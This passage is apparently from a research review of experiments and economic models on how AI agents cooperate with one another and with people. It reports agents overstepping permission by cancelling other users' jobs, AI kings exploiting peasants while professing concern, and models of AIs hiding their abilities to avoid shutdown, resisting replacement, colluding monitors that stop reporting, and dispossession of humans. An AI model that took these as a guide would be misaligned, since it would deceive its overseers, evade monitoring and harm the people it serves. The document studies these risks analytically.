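Kings played by GPT-4o, the mildest of the OpenAI models, took roughly $15 to $20 a round until the end and then about $75. That gained them about $6 and cost the peasants about $56. One king explained that in the final month "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Two annotators read a sample of these kings' explanations and classed 90% as showing concern for the group, so a king could evidently express such concern while following a plan that also benefited himself.

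Groups of equal Llama, Grok and Gemini agents did no better, earning exactly $920 in every run. They would earn this amount by taking $60 in each of the first eleven rounds and then emptying the pool, which leaves each agent with $10 in the last round instead of $20. The prospect of further rounds, together with a limit on what any one agent could take, probably preserved the pool among equals.

Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings were closest to human kings because they took $17.40 in the first round, close to the human average of $18.16. But the human figure seems to count only what a king took beyond the $30 open to everyone, since the human kings took about $48 in all. The human kings also played only once, so it is fairer to compare them with a model's last round. In that round, GPT-4o's kings took about nine tenths of what the peasants had left, while the human kings took about two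 thirds.

Nobody loses real money in SovSim, and a model may treat the game as a puzzle about payoffs but treat real people differently. There were also few runs. Borah set the models to choose their most likely output each time, so five runs of one model could be almost identical and provide little more evidence than one. At higher randomness settings, GPT-4o's groups survived under a king in four of five runs, and GPT-4o-mini's still never survived.

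All eleven models are now old. The newest from OpenAI was GPT-5, and none was a Claude model. No one seems to have published SovSim results for their successors, so the figures for particular models are weak evidence about current ones. Comparing the same model with and without a king's power is more useful, because its behavior often changed greatly.

### A weak model among strong ones

Agents can also be unequal in ability under the same rules. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports on repeated games in which agents publicly announce a move and then make any move they like. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. The models interpreted the announcements differently, which put Llama at a disadvantage.

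A Claude agent among GPT agents earned 2.00 per round, exactly as much as they did. All of them made the selfish move in every round, so the equal earnings didn't come from cooperation. Agents of similar ability had no way to take advantage of one another. The earnings gaps between stronger and weaker models also depended on the rules of the game, so a weaker model won't always do as badly under other rules.

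### Rivalry between teams of agents

If rivalry between groups helped make people cooperative, it might do the same for AI agents. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tried to reproduce the theory that Efferson and colleagues tested in Papua New Guinea. They used three small models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with six copies of one model in each tournament. The prompts called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" so that their names would not influence the models' choices.

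In one version, every agent played every other, with no teams. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The last version combined the two, so agents played both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Model | Repeated games only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
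| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when both conditions applied, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it showed less understanding of the game than the others. Only Phi-4 showed a super-additive effect like the one in Efferson's simulations, since 43% is more than 21% plus 13%.

The agents' instructions could explain even this. Tonini and Galke told them to seek the highest personal score in the first version, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Two teammates earn their team six points if both cooperate, but only five if one cheats the other. An agent told to seek a high team score should therefore cooperate with teammates, and only the third version had games between teammates. The two small models followed their instructions sensibly. Because the agents neither evolved nor learned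 anything lasting, the experiment can't show that rivalry makes agents cooperative.

### Do models prefer text written by models?

Whether AI agents favour their own kind is a separate question, and it matters most when the other kind is human. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models chose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and each pair appeared in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing. Human judges chose them 36% of the time.

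The human judges' choices make it hard to argue that the models' writing was simply better. The human texts were not careless either. They were real product descriptions from shops, abstracts by researchers and plot summaries from Wikipedia, as Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al*, which responds to a comment on the study.

Either loyalty to AI or a shared taste in prose could produce these choices. To separate the two, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether each model especially preferred its own writing. If GPT-4 liked GPT-4's descriptions no more than the other four models did, it was probably not recognising itself. Across the three sets of texts, the extra preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A preference of five points would very probably have shown up in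 the data.

Models seem to prefer a style they share, and a person can acquire that style by having a model rewrite their text. This preference would still harm people who write for themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines the same problem in recruitment, where models may both write and screen applications. An employer's model could reject good applicants because of their prose, even without any notion of being on the side of AI.

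Some experiments have also found that models act to protect other models.

### How agents take sides

Language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned from human writing, and some that had been trained further, produced sentences that praised the speaker's own group and disparaged others.

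A label can also divide agents that are working together. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave groups of nine to twenty-five agents tasks such as electing a leader. The agents ran on models from several developers, and the tasks did not reward favouring one developer's models. When agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions by family. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they took about 30% more rounds to decide.

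The factions formed just as reliably when the labels were false or were only colours, and they disappeared when Del Giudice and colleagues removed the labels. The agents were therefore responding to what the prompt told them about one another, not to any real similarity. Designers can avoid these factions by leaving the labels out.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) used eighteen models to investigate the source of such favouritism. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, divided points among themselves for ten rounds. Each agent then made one-off decisions about how to split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider.

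Earlier experiments of this kind had not let the deciding agent keep any points. Under that rule, a label alone led twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models to favour insiders, who typically got about six points more than outsiders. When agents could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about two. Ten rounds of play widened it again, by between 3.5 and 8 points on eleven of these models, and agents extended the preference to strangers who merely carried their group's label.

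Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. If the history showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost vanished. If it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent also favoured the other group. On every OpenAI model, agents copied what they had seen their group do. Agents on the more capable models also gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a stingy member of their own group.

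Three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, hardly took sides in live play. They began by dividing points equally, so they never saw any favouritism to copy. When given an invented history of rivalry, Astra and Sonnet gave insiders almost six points more than outsiders, while Opus gave insiders less than one point more. But when the history showed its group being generous to outsiders, Opus copied it and favoured outsiders by about three points. A model can evidently have some resistance to favouring its own side, but Astra and Sonnet were fair in live play only because everyone around them was.

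This differs from Choi and Bowles's simulation of parochial altruism, in which the tendency is inherited. People also learn whom to favour, and Chen's results are closer to that learned behaviour. The results also mean that a fair model may become unfair when it interacts with unfair agents.

None of Chen's groups consisted of humans. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups and found that the agents favoured their own group when dividing points. This preference disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar result. The models followed a majority's opinion most readily when a label identified its members as fellow AIs, but they gave a majority labelled as human no less weight than an unlabelled one.

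A likely reason is that developers train models to take people seriously. If so, people's place inside the circle depends on that training and on agents believing they are dealing with a person. Chen's results suggest that agents that mostly deal with other agents, and often see them put people second, might copy that too, though no one has tested this directly.

### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

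Groups can also do badly when no agent is greedy or hostile. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each had an agent, and the agents all drew on one overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. In others, the agents shared a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order for food or travel.

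Paliskara and colleagues compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

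In the group orders, the single agent met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication. The team usually sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message.

Many of the failures came from inaction. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5's teams often had all the facts about an urgent patient and still booked a later day. Seeing the patient sooner required moving a routine appointment, and each agent was responsible only for its own patient.

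In the computing-budget task, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same task, presumably because someone was setting priorities. But the users whose jobs were cut had not agreed to this, and the total does not show their losses.

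Simple changes improved the teams' results. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the computing teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own and instructions to create the most value overall. Teams of every size did better with a leader. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%. For group orders, blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages helped, but letting only a leader place the order made little difference.

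Leaders usually helped here, although SovSim might suggest that a group of agents is safer without one. These leaders had no stake in any particular job, unlike Borah's kings, who had payoffs of their own to pursue. Teams also improved when their leader could only give advice, so the benefit did not depend on power over the other agents. A single agent that serves everyone does have such power, and if it ranks a user's request last, there is no other agent to object.

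## Humans and AI far stronger than they are

The researchers who ran these experiments could switch their agents off at any time, and the agents needed computers that people had built and powered. A far more capable AI might be able to stop people from switching it off and to build and power its own computers. People would then have about as little leverage as the players who faced a king in Cox's game.

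In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that most of the usual explanations of human cooperation would not extend to cooperation between AIs and people. Reciprocity makes sense only while each side can benefit the other. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and Hendrycks thinks that AIs far more capable than any human would gain little from working with people, though they could still gain from working with one another. Kin selection wouldn't help, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Competition between groups could further discourage cooperation with people. If people add nothing to a group, a group of AIs alone will do better than a mixed one, and its members may treat people as outsiders.

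A very intelligent AI might also reason its way to better morals, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if moral claims can be true, the true ones are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. An AI whose goal was the greatest total pleasure, for example, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with happier machines.

People often shorten the argument about reciprocity to "we don't trade with ants." Grace (2023) objects that our strength isn't the reason we don't. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For perhaps $5 they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, and they could also clean the insides of pipes, which people find very hard to do. We can't force them to do this work. We don't buy it either, because we can't tell ants what we want or make a deal they would remember.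 An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't arise.

Grace is right that the strong can have good reason to trade with the weak. But ants can do things that people can't, and Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Grace adds that even a creature without skills can offer to move out of the way. That offer is worth only the effort it saves the stronger party in removing the creature by force, so the weak lose leverage as removal gets easier.

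### How long could trade protect people?

Mohseni turned this dispute into a bargaining model. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. Suppose that AI technology raises s to 10. Humans can then reach 0.63 with only a tenth of the resources, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. The share that makes them exactly as well off as before is x_h, which here is 0.1.

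Let θ (theta) be the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without any human help. An AI that doesn't care about people will pay them only to keep that help. If it leaves them a share x, it works with 1 − x at full productivity. If it leaves them nothing, it works with everything at a fraction θ of full productivity. Paying them is better for the AI only if 1 − x > θ, so the most it will give them is 1 − θ. For people to end up above their former level, 1 − θ must be more than x_h, which means that θ must be below 0.9. (This assumes that it takes no more than a tenth of the resources to keep human workers and institutions going.)

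At θ = 0.8, the AI would give people up to 0.2, twice what they need. At θ = 0.95, it would give at most 0.05, half what they need. The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition because a more capable AI gains more both from human help and from the resources it would have to give up.

People may have a second kind of leverage, the damage they can do if bargaining fails. Let γ (gamma) be this damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources at full productivity. The most the AI will give then rises to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent, people can keep their former level only if γ is more than 0.1. If they can destroy half a unit of output, γ is 0.5 for an AI with a capability of 1 but only 0.05 for an AI with a capability of 10.

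Mohseni assumes that γ will shrink in this way as AI improves. It might not, because destroying a power station does more damage when more depends on it, though a stronger AI would also be better at preventing the attack. Even if people can still do harm, that ability is a poor basis for a partnership. An independent AI that cooperates with people only because they are dangerous would be better off without them, so it has a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

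The condition on θ shows only that a good bargain is possible. An AI with all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working. If a share of 0.05 were enough, their payoff would be 0.39, about 62% of its former level, even if the AI could do nothing without them. They would accept this as long as a breakdown would leave them even worse off. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. Trade without care could have kept people above their former level in 62% of them, but did so in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts, but they show how often the stronger side's bargaining power let it take gains that could have kept people above that level.

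Leverage also belongs to whoever controls what the AI needs, and that may be only some people. If several groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the chips and other inputs that an AI depends on. They stay above their former level even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until θ passes about 0.92. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a great deal when θ is 0.5. This gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else bargains less effectively and would lose more in a conflict, which is plausible for people whom the AI can easily replace with one another.

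### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that people will become useless is that people and AI can both gain from trade even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write a hundred reports or clean ten rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. For each room cleaned, the AI gives up the time to write ten reports, while the person gives up the time to write only one. If the AI gives the person two reports for each room, both gain. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argues on these grounds that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited.

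The argument is correct about the exchange of work, but a person also uses food, land and energy. Suppose the resources needed to support the person for an hour could instead run enough AI to write twenty reports. An hour of the person's cleaning frees the AI to write at most ten, so the AI gains more by taking the resources, however low the wage. Smith allows this exception and says that if energy can be turned into computing, it might be worthwhile to starve people and make more AI. In the model, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1, but people need it to be below 0.9. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most cost more to feed than their work was worth.

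It is uncertain whether θ will rise that far. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never reach 1. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people's interest in one another to give them a lasting advantage. That interest could keep people employing one another, but it wouldn't make an AI need them.

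### How much care would be enough?

In Mohseni's model, α (alpha) is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1, and 1 − α is the weight it gives to its own goal. The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is the output towards its goal that it gets from one unit of resources.

If the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear, leaving people the share x_h reduces its own output by κx_h and gives them a payoff of 0.63. It gains by doing this only if 0.63α is more than (1 − α)κx_h. The required α is therefore at least

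κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

The table shows this minimum for three levels of capability, along with the α required if the AI has all the bargaining power. The requirement always lies between these two figures. The last column gives the minimum if people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, so that s is 10, then 100, then 1,000.

| AI capability κ | Minimum α | α if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum α if human productivity keeps pace |
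|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

At a capability of 100, the AI must give the human payoff about sixteen times as much weight as its own output. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but the trend matters. As the AI becomes more capable, it gives up more output by leaving anything to people, so it must put more weight on their payoff to do so.

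The AI must also care about how people actually fare. If an AI has an α of 0.94, but only half of what it regards as human welfare depends on how people actually fare, it will behave like an AI with an α of 0.89, which isn't enough at a capability of 100.

### Goals that nothing satisfies

The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from a little more land or energy must keep growing relative to the value people would get from the same amount. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in discussions of AI risk, would meet this condition, but an AI that wanted to run one factory well and had no use for a second would not.

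Mohseni reran the parameter combinations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability. None required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42% when the goals were insatiable. But an AI with limited goals still needs some reason to leave resources to people if it has any other use for them.

As the last column of the table shows, an AI that cares moderately about people will also remain good enough if they learn to live as well on ever smaller shares of resources. But at a capability of 100, they would have to live as well as before on a thousandth of the resources. Great economic growth could make such a share large in absolute terms. Without that growth, it is hard to imagine people living as well on so little, since they need a certain amount of food, land and energy, and technology can reduce these needs only so far.

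There are reasons to expect at least some AIs to have insatiable goals. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, and a company that wants the highest possible profit may give its AI one. But developers can choose limited goals, and nobody has shown that capability by itself makes a goal insatiable. Mohseni's claim that people would eventually need AI to care about them almost perfectly is therefore less well supported than the claim that an independent AI would have to care about people at least somewhat to leave them what they need.

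### When uncaring versions spread

Developers copy, alter and retire many versions of an AI, and Mohseni also asks which versions would spread. Suppose a caring version leaves people a tenth of its resources and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch an uncaring version with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. If versions multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, uncaring ones spread when σq is less than 0.1, because they then lose a smaller share on average than caring ones give up.

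For example, if monitors catch one uncaring version in ten and take half its resources, uncaring versions keep 95% of their resources on average, while caring versions keep 90%. Uncaring versions that start as 1% of the population will make up half of it after 85 rounds of copying. If monitors catch three in ten, uncaring versions keep only 85% on average and die out.

The penalty can be any loss, such as customers leaving or a developer retiring the version. People can make the penalty far larger than 0.1 as long as they decide which AIs to copy and can tell the versions apart.

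Uncaring versions are harder to catch if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because monitors that stop caring also stop reporting. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of uncaring versions if all the monitors cared, and each version caught loses half its resources. Uncaring versions then die out if they start below 75% of the population and take over if they start above it. If monitors would catch only 25% even when they all cared, the tipping point falls to 20%. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

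### Would a selfish AI restrain itself?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) makes the best case that people could do tolerably well under an AI that doesn't care about them at all. Thompson starts with an AI that wants zinc for paperclips and can either buy or steal it. The AI will buy if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

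If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only a little to keep them from leaving. If they can't leave, the AI still has reason not to ruin them, because it will want more zinc from them next year. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who can collect more in the long run from subjects who have something left to invest.

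Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by taxing people moderately. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. It will tax them if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can either tax people, which yields T = 6 every period, or seize everything, which yields S = 10 immediately and s = 2 in each later period. The AI will tax people if δ, the weight it gives the next period relative to the current one, is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 over time and seizing everything is worth 28. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, meaning that its δ is high, because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan.

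The result depends on s being low. Thompson justifies this by saying that people who have lost everything stop producing much. But an AI that doesn't need them could use the seized land and energy itself. If this brought it 8 a year, seizing everything would be worth 82, compared with 60 for taxing, and the gap would be wider for a more patient AI. Thompson replies that an AI might leave routine work to people because of comparative advantage, but that argument fails when their upkeep uses resources that the AI could put to better use.

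Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. People could produce just enough to live on, so that there is little to steal, and demand payment in advance for anything more. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Even someone who can't defend their property can withhold future work, although this too gives them leverage only if the other side wants the work. For an AI that needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests bribing it to do less damage, but people might have nothing it wants.

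Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But Thompson's non-catastrophic outcomes include permanent taxation by an unaccountable ruler and even slavery, reasoning that a patient owner would feed and educate useful slaves. Mohseni would count many of these outcomes as failures, because people would be worse off than before AI. An owner's self-interest is also poor protection, as the conduct of British planters after 1807 showed.

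### Rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace while people still have something to offer. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI then has a reason to resist, people have a reason to disable it, and each side does best by striking first. Hobbes gave much the same explanation of war among equals.

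Threats of punishment add little here, because the AI already expects to be shut down. People also can't credibly promise not to shut it down, since they could break the promise as AI became more capable. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce many small trades like this, but not a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the wronged side might not survive to sue. Over time, the trades would be worth much more to both sides than a war.

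The proposal would probably help with AIs of moderate strength. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable ones, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Contracts make cooperation more valuable to an AI only if people have something to sell. Enforcing them also requires a court that the AI can't safely ignore. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on what that AI cares about.

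An early agreement could still matter after people had lost their leverage if it continued to bind the AI, but an AI that expects to grow stronger can't easily promise to keep today's terms. People who foresee this may stop its development even when both sides could gain from continuing. In one of Mohseni's examples, people wastefully stopped development in 65% of possible futures when the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86% when its level of care, α, was 0.8. The figure was higher with the more caring AI because it had already given people such a good deal that they had more to lose. The problem disappeared only when α was above about 0.995.

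A policy of stopping any very capable AI also gives such AIs a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to an AI, and that evaluators catch 30% of attempts to hide abilities. Hiding them then gains the AI 7 on average, so it is worthwhile if the downsides for the AI are less than 7. Caring AIs also want to continue, so they have the same incentive, and finding that an AI has hidden its abilities doesn't show that it is hostile.

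### Too weak to be worth harming

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports similar rights and is more hopeful about the period after people lose their influence. Barnett expects that as AI takes over the economy, harming people will become easier but less important to an AI's goals. Barnett compares people in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who are no threat to most people's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to work against them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Barnett also thinks AI will create enough wealth for people to have at least a comfortable retirement.

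This is a serious objection to the idea that a powerful AI would go out of its way to kill everyone. Mohseni accepts it for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have, since people would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. But an AI can harm people without being hostile to them. It could outbid them for land and energy, much as people clear a forest without wishing to hurt the animals in it. The history of foragers isn't reassuring either, since farming states destroyed many of their bands.

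People may also want to be able to correct the AI, beyond having a comfortable retirement. The AI would then have to accept interference with its goals, and the more effective the corrections are, the more it must care about people to accept them. Mohseni shows that some care is then necessary even if the AI's goals are limited and supporting people takes few resources.

Barnett also argues that people learned most of their norms through cultural evolution, because the norms worked, and that AIs facing similar problems should adopt similar ones. That may be true of norms for how AIs deal with one another, but AIs would learn to respect people's property this way only if failing to do so caused them trouble. A critic replied that laws are much harder to uphold among selfish AIs. In human societies, most police officers and judges want to do what others regard as right, so they enforce rules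 against the few people who don't, but if nearly everyone were looking for a safe way to cheat, the enforcers would be too.

### Several AIs of equal strength

Cooperative AIs could join forces against any AI that tried to exploit others. Hendrycks considers this one of the more promising safeguards, and compares it to Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. Perhaps no AI would be strong enough to defeat all the others, just as no forager is strong enough to defeat the rest of the band.

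Competition would also help people as long as they were useful. Several AIs that wanted human workers would bid against one another, and Mohseni shows that this could raise the human share as high as 1 − θ, the full value of people's help. At θ = 0.8 they would get 0.2, twice what they need. But at θ = 0.95 even the strongest competition would bring them only 0.05, because it raises the price of human help without making the AIs need it more.

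Gavrilets's model of bystanders suggests that if one AI robbed people who were no longer useful, the other AIs would have good reason to step in, even if they cared nothing about the victims, because the theft would reduce their own share of influence. Suppose that three AIs have one unit of resources each, people have one unit, and each AI's influence is proportional to the square of its resources. If one AI takes everything people have, its share of the three AIs' combined influence rises from 33% to 67%, and each of the others falls from 33% to 17%.

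However, if the AIs divide people's resources equally, each has a third more than before and still has 33% of the influence. No AI has gained an advantage over the others, so the selfish reason to protect people disappears. Barnett's critic also argued that AIs that don't care about people could all gain by agreeing to take everything people own. Rough equals have made such agreements before. In 1884 and 1885, European powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

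AIs might find this kind of agreement hard to reach. They would have to trust one another to stop at an equal share, and some resources, such as the best sites for power stations, are hard to divide. An AI might also worry that it will one day be the weakest, which would give it a reason to support a law that protects every owner, however weak. People could benefit from such a law. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it matters more than whether AIs share our values, because people could then live on income from what they own. But the AIs could write a law that protects only AIs. Hume thought that we would likewise leave unprotected any creatures who could never make us feel their resentment.

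People would have better prospects if one of the AIs cared about them and could punish the others for mistreating them, as Bob did for his dog. Only giving people resources would protect them less. If three AIs each control a third of all resources, and one of them alone gives people a tenth of the total, it gives up 30% of what it has. The other two keep everything they have and grow faster, so the AI that gave eventually has less influence than they do. Mohseni finds that even if all the AIs care somewhat, they will leave the giving to whichever cares most. The caring AI would therefore have to use its strength early to make the others contribute, or at least leave people's property alone.

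The number of AIs also matters less than how independent they are of one another. If they are copies of one model, or one company runs them all, they may bargain as a single party, leaving people no rivalry to benefit from.
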